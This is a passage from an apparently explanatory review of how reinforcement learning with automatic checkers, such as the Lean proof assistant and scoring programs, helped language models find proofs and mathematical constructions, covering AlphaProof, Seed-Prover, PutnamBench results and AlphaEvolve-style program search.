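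In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion by controlling which methods a model had seen for an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and made them wrap around, so that 10 + 1 = 0. Suppose *x* + 3 + 1 = 3. Solving forward means carrying *x* through the steps to get *x* + 4 = 3, which gives *x* = 10. Solving backward means starting with the result, 3, and subtracting 1 and then 3 to get −1, which is the same as 10.

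The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the forward method, the backward method or a random mixture of both, and then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward-only models at about 50 per cent. The models that knew both methods reached at least 95 per cent, because they learned to work backwards when a number was unknown and forwards otherwise. None of the models taught only one method invented the other, even though the forward-only model already had to subtract to solve *x* + 4 = 3 and so had at least some of the skills the backward method requires.

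In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that a model could learn new procedures. They trained a small network on chains of rules for replacing symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. They knew everything in the training text, so they could check every step the model wrote. At first, the rewards made individual steps more reliable. Then the model began to merge steps. For example, a model that can turn A into B and B into C might learn to turn A directly into C. Filtering and retraining, by comparison, did well early on but levelled off and produced many invalid shortcuts. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on a task about simplifying logic circuits. In 16 tries, the trained model found compressed solutions that the starting model had rarely found in 1,024.

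The two studies may disagree because one missing method was closer than the other to what the models already did. A model that writes A, B, C needs to skip only one step by chance to earn a reward for the shortcut. A model that works forwards has to reverse the whole solution to earn a reward for working backwards, because a half-reversed solution earns nothing. The forward method also succeeded often enough to keep earning rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that new procedures depended on the training text, appearing only if it had organised the single steps into longer reductions.

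The experiments therefore support different senses of "beyond", and each began with different seed knowledge:

| Study | Sense that the result supports | What the model had beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Hu and colleagues | New instances of a known kind | Methods from its text and 1,000 practice problems |
| Yuan and colleagues | New combinations, some outside the starting model's effective support | Every function, taught separately, and a general knowledge of code |
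| Sun, Cao and colleagues | Answers outside effective support, and new combinations in code | The rules of the language, partial credit from tests and a general knowledge of code |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers outside effective support | Every arithmetic operation, and some exposure to each setting |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | New instances, with a better choice of method | Every method that the model ended up using |
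| Abdulsalam and colleagues | New combinations outside effective support | Every single step, arranged into longer procedures |

None of the experiments tests for results new to everyone, because the researchers designed the tasks and could compute or check the answers themselves.

### Problems written by models

In these experiments, people also decided what the models would practise. *Absolute Zero* (2025) hands that job to the model itself. A pretrained model first produces a small collection of programs, then repeatedly writes new ones with earlier tasks as examples. A computer runs each new program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. If it passes, it becomes material for three kinds of task. Take a program that doubles every letter and then alternates the case:

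- Deduction: given the program and the input "ht", predict the output, "hHtT".
- Abduction: given the program and the output "hHtT", find an input that produces it. Both "ht" and "HT" are correct, and running the program confirms either.
- Induction: given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

Nobody has to write the problems or answers, so the number of practice tasks is practically unlimited. But the model draws on what it learned from human text to propose programs, and running a program shows that a task has a definite answer, not that solving it would teach the model anything.

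He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write practice material for a weaker one. From about 100 keywords, Claude wrote programs that each generate problems of adjustable difficulty and check the answers. One of them fills a grid with numbers and asks for the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
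| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

A solver that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the lower number ends with a total of 25. The best path goes down the left side and along the bottom, for a total of 24. The checker computes the minimum by working through the grid cell by cell, so it can reject 25 even if no one, including Claude, has solved this grid before.

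After filtering, 418 of these programs remained, and He and colleagues used them to generate 16,000 problems. Training on these improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

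A greater variety of programs helped even when the total number of problems stayed the same. Checkers written as code produced a relative gain of 14 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 4 per cent for answers written by Claude. This suggests that the code added something Claude's own reasoning could not reliably supply.

The gains in mathematics are evidence of new instances and perhaps new combinations, since the training included no maths benchmark problems. But the gains are in average scores for single answers, which can rise without any change in effective support. Qwen2.5 models also sometimes improve for reasons unrelated to useful feedback.

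ReSyn also kept a good deal of human guidance. The researchers got many of the keywords by showing Claude problems from existing benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, and added others about algorithms by hand. Claude judged whether each program was suitable, and a final filter kept only those whose problems became harder for Claude as the difficulty setting rose. That filter removed any program whose problems Claude did not solve at any setting, even if its checker was correct.

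## How did systems trained inside Lean learn to find proofs?

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that practised on real mathematics with Lean checking its proofs. It trained at a far larger scale than the tasks in the previous section, which were small enough for researchers to control. AlphaProof became known for its result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

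### Eighty million statements

Lean can check a proof of anything stated in its language, but people had stated relatively few problems in it. Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 versions of each problem. A summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* puts the translator's success rate on a single try at 60 per cent, so many of the statements probably differed from the original problems.

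These errors do limited damage, because Lean checks the statement as written and proving a slightly different theorem is still practice. Some mistranslated statements are false, though. For example, every positive whole number except 1 has a prime factor, but if the translator drops "except 1", the statement has no proof. AlphaProof can still learn from it by proving that it is false, which only requires giving 1 as a counterexample. In the supplement to their paper, Hubert and colleagues report a "disprove rate" of 50 per cent, which suggests that about half of the attempts in the main training run aimed to disprove the statement.

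AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It first trained on 300 billion tokens, then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib that each pair a goal with the tactic a human used next. It then went through a million steps of reinforcement learning, in which 10 per cent of the training examples still came from the Mathlib set.

The software also used weights to choose which problems to practise. Problems labelled "interesting", presumably those that the network proved only some of the time, got a weight of 1. Problems it had neither proved nor disproved got 0.1, fully mastered problems got 0.001 and disproved ones got zero. Each failure also increased the search budget for the next attempt at that problem. The budget started at 250 simulated steps and grew by 17 per cent per failure, reaching its limit of 16,000 after 27 failures. This partly avoids the waste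 in basic GRPO, which gives a problem that is always too hard the same small group of samples every time.

### Searching over goals

For any goal, the network suggests tactics and estimates how promising the goal is. A tree search uses both, in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess and Go. Goals correspond to board positions, and tactics to moves. Unlike legal chess moves, the possible tactics in Lean are unlimited, so the search considers only those that the network suggests. It starts with six per goal and can add more later.

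The search has to divide its time between tactics that have worked well so far and those it has hardly tried. AlphaZero's standard rule is to pick the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and there are two tactics. One has *Q* = 0.6 and *P* = 0.7 after 20 tries, so its score is about 0.75. The other has *Q* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.2 after one try, so its score is about 0.96. The search tries the second tactic next, even though its average result so far is lower.

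Unlike a move in chess, a tactic can split a goal into several parts, all of which must be proved. Induction, for example, leaves one goal for the starting case and another for the step from *n* to *n* + 1. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by one of the system's developers, AlphaProof scores such a split by its hardest part. If the starting case has an estimated 99 per cent chance of being proved and the step only 2 per cent, averaging them would give a nearly hopeless split a score of about 50 per cent.

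When Lean accepts a complete proof, the proof's steps become new training examples, much as in the expert iteration described earlier. The network learns to immediately suggest steps that previously had to be found by search, so the next search can go further.

The resulting proofs can be very short. One problem from the 2020 IMO has four positive numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

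$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$$

AlphaProof cites a Mathlib theorem about weighted averages to show that the product of powers is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². It then uses an automatic tactic to prove the remaining inequality, with a few cubes and other expressions as hints. Well-known human solutions start with the same theorem. Longer proofs in the supplement are almost unreadable, and they can stop working when Lean's library changes. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread that Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team opened in 2025, a mathematician reports that he pasted one into a newer version and got an error because a tactic had been rewritten.

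### Training on a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after receiving the question. It generates up to millions of variants of the problem, tries to prove them, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts and tries the original again. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. A variant might cover only even numbers, only rational numbers or only numbers below some limit, according to examples Rute (2024) relays from a podcast interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind.

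The opening problem of the 2024 IMO shows how this could help. It asks which real numbers α make

$$\lfloor\alpha\rfloor+\lfloor2\alpha\rfloor+\dots+\lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$$

a multiple of *n* for every positive whole number *n*, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A natural variant allows only whole numbers α. Nothing then needs rounding, and the sum is α*n*(*n* + 1)/2. Dividing by *n* leaves α(*n* + 1)/2, which is whole for every *n* exactly when α is even. Even numbers turn out to be the answer to the full problem too, so all that remains is to rule out fractions.

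A system training in Lean earns no reward for half a proof. It can, however, earn a full reward for proving a variant of the theorem, so variants can provide intermediate rewards, much like the separate parts of the hundred-bit proof in the opening section.

The supplement gives solve rates at four levels of computing effort. A TPU-day is one day of running one TPU, Google's AI chip. The Putnam is a North American contest for undergraduates.

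| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
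| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

(The 39.5 per cent for Putnam geometry looks out of place and may be a misprint.)

The 50 TPU-day runs used 100 times as much computing as the 12 TPU-hour searches, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computing alone. Linear algebra offers a partial check, because 360 times more searching there raised the solve rate by only 0.2 points, whereas switching to test-time training, with 100 times more computing, raised it by 11.1. Analysis and combinatorics show a weaker version of the same pattern. In these subjects the search seems to have nearly run out of proofs that the network could suggest, and practice on variants let the system find more. That is some evidence of a system leaving its effective support,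 though only for one problem at a time and with a great deal of computing.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the 2024 IMO together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry. People translated the six problems into formal language by hand. Several problems also asked for an answer, such as all pairs of numbers with some property, and AlphaProof needed a candidate answer before it could prove it. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the forum thread, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model with access to Python, generated hundreds of candidates, and the right answer was among them every time.

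AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, but the systems' slowest solution took three days.

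Opinions differed on how creative the proofs were. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped to mark them, called one "non-obvious construction" very impressive. *alphaproof and the imo*, a sceptical commentary, concluded that AlphaProof still could not do anything humans would consider creative. AlphaProof could not have memorised the solutions, because the problems were written for the contest, but the organisers already knew how to solve them. The proofs therefore seem more like new combinations of known ideas than discoveries. According to Nature Asia, Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the system is limited on other kinds of difficult problems, and its combinatorics scores were low even with the most compute.

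### Building proofs out of lemmas

AlphaProof checks its work in Lean after every tactic. Other developers trained language models to write a complete proof and check it once at the end. Anyone can download the weights of two such models from 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2. On PutnamBench, a set of formal Putnam problems that has grown from 657 to 672, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86, according to a leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had 1,024 tries per problem, while Goedel-Prover-V2 had 184 and could also correct its own mistakes.

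ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 331 by working in medium-sized pieces. As *Seed-Prover* (2025) explains, the model writes lemmas, or smaller theorems, before the main proof. Lean checks each lemma separately, so a failed attempt can still leave some proved facts to reuse. The system has three levels of effort:

- Light: it revises each attempt up to 8 or 16 times with the help of Lean's error messages. One problem from the 2022 IMO took this setting no more than 256 drafts, but needed a budget of 8,192 attempts without revision.
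- Medium: it also takes the hard lemmas that an attempt left unproved and works on each one separately.
- Heavy: it starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, such as that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one, and after several days it has a few thousand proved facts. The most useful few hundred go into the prompt for the main proof.

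The software chooses these facts by favouring lemmas that the model rarely managed to prove, because those often turned out to be crucial. The heavy setting serves a similar purpose to AlphaProof's variants, but it stores what it has found as text that people can read and does not change the model's weights. Lean has checked all of this text.

At the 2025 IMO, Seed-Prover and a companion geometry program solved four of the six problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. People again translated the problems. Seed-Prover was still weaker in combinatorics, where it solved 7 of 14 past IMO problems, compared with 72 of 85 in algebra.

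Open models have improved much more slowly. *Compile to Compress* (2026) used Lean's error messages to improve Goedel-Prover-V2, and the resulting model solved 110 problems on PutnamBench. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) came out two months later but reports its own 93 as the best open result. Its results also show how much compute blind sampling takes. The model solved 48 problems with 32 tries each, 59 with 64 and 93 with 2,048, so 64 times as many tries didn't quite double the score.

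### Planning in ordinary language

Language models are often better at finding a proof in English than at writing it in Lean. Some of the hardest problems for Seed-Prover on one school-level benchmark were easy to reason about informally, but they needed facts about the roots of polynomials that are awkward to use in Lean. This suggests letting one model find the idea and another write the formal proof. Hilbert, a 2025 system, paired a general reasoning model with a specialised Lean prover and solved 462 PutnamBench problems.

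*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) develops this idea with three models:

1. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, broken into lemmas.
2. A second model turns it into a Lean sketch, in which every lemma has a precise statement but only `sorry` for a proof.
3. A third model tries to prove or disprove each lemma in Lean, and can search Mathlib and run Python programs along the way.

If a lemma is too hard, the system writes an informal proof of it and splits the lemma up again. If a lemma is false, the second model revises the sketch. Lean alone can't train this second model, because it would accept a sketch whose only lemma restates the original problem. ByteDance therefore rewarded a sketch only if it had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure, and a language model judged the lemmas to be true and useful. The reward thus depended partly on a model's opinion, but Lean still had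 to accept the finished proof.

The third model trained by reinforcement learning with a simple reward of +1 if Lean accepted the proof and −1 if it didn't. Over about 1,000 steps, its success rate on the practice problems rose from about 50 to nearly 90 per cent, and its tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10. With modest computing, this model alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, more than the full earlier Seed-Prover system solved at its medium setting, and the complete new system solved 580.

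ByteDance removed any practice problem that the starting model could never prove, with or without a summary of its earlier failures. The model therefore did not have to find a first success during training, which is where basic GRPO gets stuck. But ByteDance kept problems that the model could prove only with a summary, and trained the model to prove them without one. This could let the model directly prove problems that used to take several rounds of failure. These results show that rewards from Lean made the model much more effective, but the improvement could come mostly from making rare successes common.

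### PutnamBench after AlphaProof

The leading scores on PutnamBench have risen quickly:

| System | Problems solved | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 tries |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 tries |
| Seed-Prover, July 2025 | 331 | 18 days on one Nvidia H20 chip |
| AlphaProof, November 2025 | 56.1% | 500 TPU-days |
| Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 tries on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 | 580 | 10 days on one H20 chip |
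| Aleph Prover, January 2026 | 668 | $68 on average |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | 672 | $74 on average |

Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, completed the benchmark on 25 August 2026. *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the system's average proof ran to 924 lines and took about six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean. In 28 cases the formal statement didn't match the English problem, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted the company's corrections. No prover could be expected to score 100 per cent until someone had corrected the false statements.

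Most of these problems have had published solutions for decades, so they are weak evidence of reasoning beyond the training text. The Putnam exam of 6 December 2025 is a better test. Axiom's AxiomProver received the problems during the exam. It solved all 12 in Lean, eight within the exam time, according to the company's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11.

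General models soon matched the specialised ones. In December 2025, G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) reported that ordinary coding agents with simple instructions had proved 213 PutnamBench problems. A month later, Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, announced a system built entirely on general models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, with no extra training for Lean. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) also solved all 12 with Claude Opus 4.7 in a loop with Lean, though by then the problems had been public for months. Unlike DeepMind and ByteDance, the developers of these systems did not need to run a large training programme inside Lean. The companies behind the general models may have done so, but they disclose little about their training.

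The systems still perform differently on harder tests. On 41 theorems from recent research papers, Aleph Prover proved 14 in May 2026, compared with seven for GPT-5.5 and six for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Logical Intelligence. Lean's website now hosts lean-eval, a successor to PutnamBench, and Axiom Prover leads its leaderboard with 264 problems solved. The problems tend to be hard theorems whose proofs people have already published in ordinary language, so a high score shows skill at formalising difficult mathematics more than at discovering it.

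### Olympiad gold without Lean

In 2025, a version of Gemini solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal, writing its proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean. DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also reached gold level on that year's problems. *Seed-Prover 1.5* notes that the DeepSeek model also scored almost perfectly on the 2024 Putnam, while AlphaProof scored 56.1 per cent on the full set of Putnam problems, which are easier on average. The paper asks whether formal proving is still worth the effort.

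A model can therefore produce correct proofs at this level without a formal checker when it answers, but someone still has to find out which proofs are correct. At an Olympiad, experts read a handful of solutions to problems they know well. They could not do the same for the 12,119 lemmas and theorems in Aleph Prover's PutnamBench solutions, or for a long proof of something nobody has proved before. The advantage of using Lean at answer time is that a person can rely on a proof without reading it, provided the theorem is stated correctly.

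The gold medals are weaker evidence about how the models were trained. A model that answers in English may have learned to reason with the help of automatic checkers, as DeepSeek-R1 did, and Gemini's result does not show how large a role such training played.

According to a summary of *DeepSeekMath-V2*, one trained language model graded proofs against a rubric, another model checked the grading, and the proof writer learned from the resulting scores. This shows that a model can learn to write Olympiad-level proofs from rewards that don't come from Lean. But final-answer checks may have shaped the proof writer, or the model it started from, at an earlier stage, so the result doesn't show that it could have learned this without any automatic checking.

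These contests also don't show which kind of reward improves a model more. AlphaProof had 3 billion parameters and wrote only Lean, whereas its rivals in 2025 were general models that had probably been trained on far more text. A fair comparison would give two copies of one base model the same problems and computing budget, train one with rewards from Lean and the other with rewards from a learned grader, and test both on unpublished problems. It would also let both copies answer in English, because the copy trained in Lean could otherwise win just by being better at writing Lean.

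## What can a model discover when a running program scores its answers?

A Lean proof either passes or fails. Many open problems instead ask for the largest, smallest or fastest object of some kind, and a short program can measure how good a proposed answer is. One such problem is to fit 26 circles of any sizes into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A program can check that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap, then add up the radii. In early 2025 the highest known total was 2.634. A packing with a total of 2.635 would have been new, and the program could have confirmed its total without being given the best possible one.

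### A pool of programs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that connects a language model to a scoring program, called an evaluator. It repeats four steps:

1. The software takes some of the better programs from a pool and puts them in a prompt.
2. The model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the object it produces.
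4. The software adds the program to the pool with its score.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. Only the programs in its prompt improve.

FunSearch looked for programs that build an object, not for the object itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that this might help because short programs can build many elegant mathematical objects, but not most of the mediocre objects where a search could get stuck.

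FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without taking three in a line. The grid has three positions in each dimension, and lines can wrap around its edges. FunSearch also found better rules for packing items into bins. Google DeepMind (2023) presented these results as the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with a language model. But FunSearch could change only one function of 10 to 20 lines, and it used millions of samples.

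### AlphaEvolve

Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a user supplies an evaluator, a starting program with the editable parts marked, and any background that might help. The system then uses:

- A database of programs and scores. It favours high scores but also keeps programs that differ from one another, so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.
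- A prompt sampler, which combines several earlier programs, their scores and the instructions.
- Two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash proposes many changes quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes fewer but better ones.
- A set of evaluators, which can try each new program on easy tests first and continue only if it does well.

In most of the maths experiments, the programs searched for an answer instead of outputting one directly. Each program received the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to a model could therefore start a computation that tried millions of objects.

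AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. The school method takes 4³ = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. When AlphaEvolve's method is applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, the number of multiplications for *n* × *n* matrices grows like *n*^2.792 instead of *n*^2.807.

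The number of multiplications rarely changes, which makes it a coarse score, so the evaluator also measured how often a program reached its lowest number from different random starting points. This could show progress before the number fell. The evaluator rounded the results to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact.

Novikov and colleagues report that nobody had beaten 49 multiplications for 4x4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic for 56 years, although a method with 47 existed for arithmetic with only 0 and 1. Other methods use fewer than 49, but they don't work on matrices split into blocks. Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's result, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. A footnote in that paper mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result, so it is less clear than the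 headlines suggested that AlphaEvolve was first.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Many of the answers it matched probably can't be improved. Many of the improvements were small. For example, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound for a problem set by Paul Erdős from 0.380927 to 0.380924. The problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often.

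### Why a graded score helps

A pass-or-fail checker could show only whether a packing beat the record. Nearly every attempt would fail, so each result would carry almost no information. A score also shows whether a new program beats the pool's median. The chance of that is closer to 50%, so the result can carry nearly one bit, and the software can use it from the start.

Small improvements can then accumulate. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix methods took 15 mutations to produce. Credit for each part makes such a search feasible, as with the hundred-bit proof in the opening section. If the model makes each of 15 necessary changes once in 50 tries, it needs about 750 tries with credit for each change, instead of 3 × 10²⁵ without it.

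The estimate assumes that each change raises the score by itself. If a better method requires a step that lowers the score, the search may never reach it. The choice of score can create or remove such obstacles. Georgiev and colleagues tried to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A count of touching cylinders doesn't change when two cylinders move closer together but still don't touch. Using a score based on distances led to faster and more successful searches.

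### Training during the search

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) also update the model's weights during the search. Their system, TTT-Discover, applies reinforcement learning to a single problem. At each of 50 steps, the open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 programs that build on solutions from the pool, and training then updates its weights. A run costs about $500. Unlike AlphaProof, which trained on variants of a hard problem, TTT-Discover can train on the problem itself because the score measures how good each solution is, not just whether it succeeds.

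Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, whereas a discovery needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore gives extra weight to the best programs. Leaving out a penalty for moving away from the original model, the advantage of program *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\text{mean of } e^{\beta r}}-1$$

where *r* is the score and β sets how strongly training favours the top. Suppose that three programs score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and β is 20. GRPO would give them advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. This formula gives −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training makes even the middle program less likely.

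TTT-Discover and other systems soon beat several of AlphaEvolve's first records. ThetaEvolve, which also trains during the search, set its record by refining one of AlphaEvolve's answers.

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 (TTT-Discover) |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50530 | 1.50317 (AlphaEvolve again), 1.50314 (ThetaEvolve), 1.50287 (TTT-Discover) |
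| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.9015 (people), 0.9610 (AlphaEvolve again) |
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 (several systems) |

TTT-Discover also wrote code for graphics chips. On one programming contest task, its program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The organisers said its strategy was similar to the best human one but better executed, which sounds like a new combination of known skills. On a second contest task, it did not beat the best human entry. Timing a program on a chip adds information about the hardware that neither the training text nor a proof assistant contains.

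### How much is due to the model, and how much to the search?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested parts of their system separately on the H100 task, with the same number of samples each time:

| Method | Best time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Independent samples | 5,352 |
| Weight updates, without reusing earlier solutions | 5,274 |
| Reusing earlier solutions, without weight updates | 2,061 |
| Both, training for a high average score | 1,986 |
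| Both, training for the best score | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference. Weight updates had almost no effect by themselves, but adding them to a system that reused solutions and favoured the best scores cut the time by another 42 per cent. Only the complete system clearly beat the best human program. These figures are the best times from individual runs on one task, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere.

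Drawing 25,600 independent samples was enough to reach 0.380906 on Erdős's problem, also beating AlphaEvolve's result. An answer new to everyone was therefore within an open model's effective support. But the model wrote optimisation code that could run for up to ten minutes instead of writing out the answer's numbers itself, so the result is partly due to ordinary numerical computing.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Results on both tasks got worse when they kept giving the model the starting program instead of improved ones, or when they left out the background information. Using only a small model also hurt results on matrix multiplication. They did not test replacing the model with random edits. Older evolutionary systems had no language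 model, so people had to write the rules for changing programs by hand. A language model can propose the kinds of changes programmers tend to make and use standard methods from its training text.

A weaker model can sometimes make up for its weakness with more tries. On the first autocorrelation inequality, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times more per token. The cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, but it failed to find the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem. TTT-Discover, using an 8-billion-parameter model, reached a bound of 1.50525 on the autocorrelation inequality, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's first result.

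The details of the evolutionary search may matter less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method, which showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six. But none of the three methods got past 438 spheres for the kissing number in 11 dimensions, while AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget.

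They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, which is risky because the ranking of methods can change with the number of runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data between computing centres, the method with the worst expected result from one run had the best expected result from 40. Much of the published ranking of these systems could therefore reflect luck or the number of runs.

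In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 steps each. On the maths tasks, the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program, so small improvements did accumulate, but over few steps, and most of the search led to dead ends. About 30 per cent of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure or made it more efficient were more likely to raise the score.

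People also deserve some of the credit. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve and the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested all lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni's team then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. On another problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions after Georgiev and colleagues told it what size was possible, without saying how to achieve it.

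Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that other experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that guided AlphaEvolve towards valid answers. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", but probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. That seems a fair description of the 2025 results, which are new to everyone but mostly come from testing combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try.

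### Scores combined with proofs

The method has since become cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings, for $28 in total. The system keeps only its current best solver instead of a database of solvers and calls the model once per step.

A score can also guide the search for an answer that Lean then checks. Georgiev and colleagues did this in 2025 for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second model, Deep Think, proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand. The four-dimensional construction closely resembled one in a published paper. The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve the paper, but its models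 may have been trained on it.

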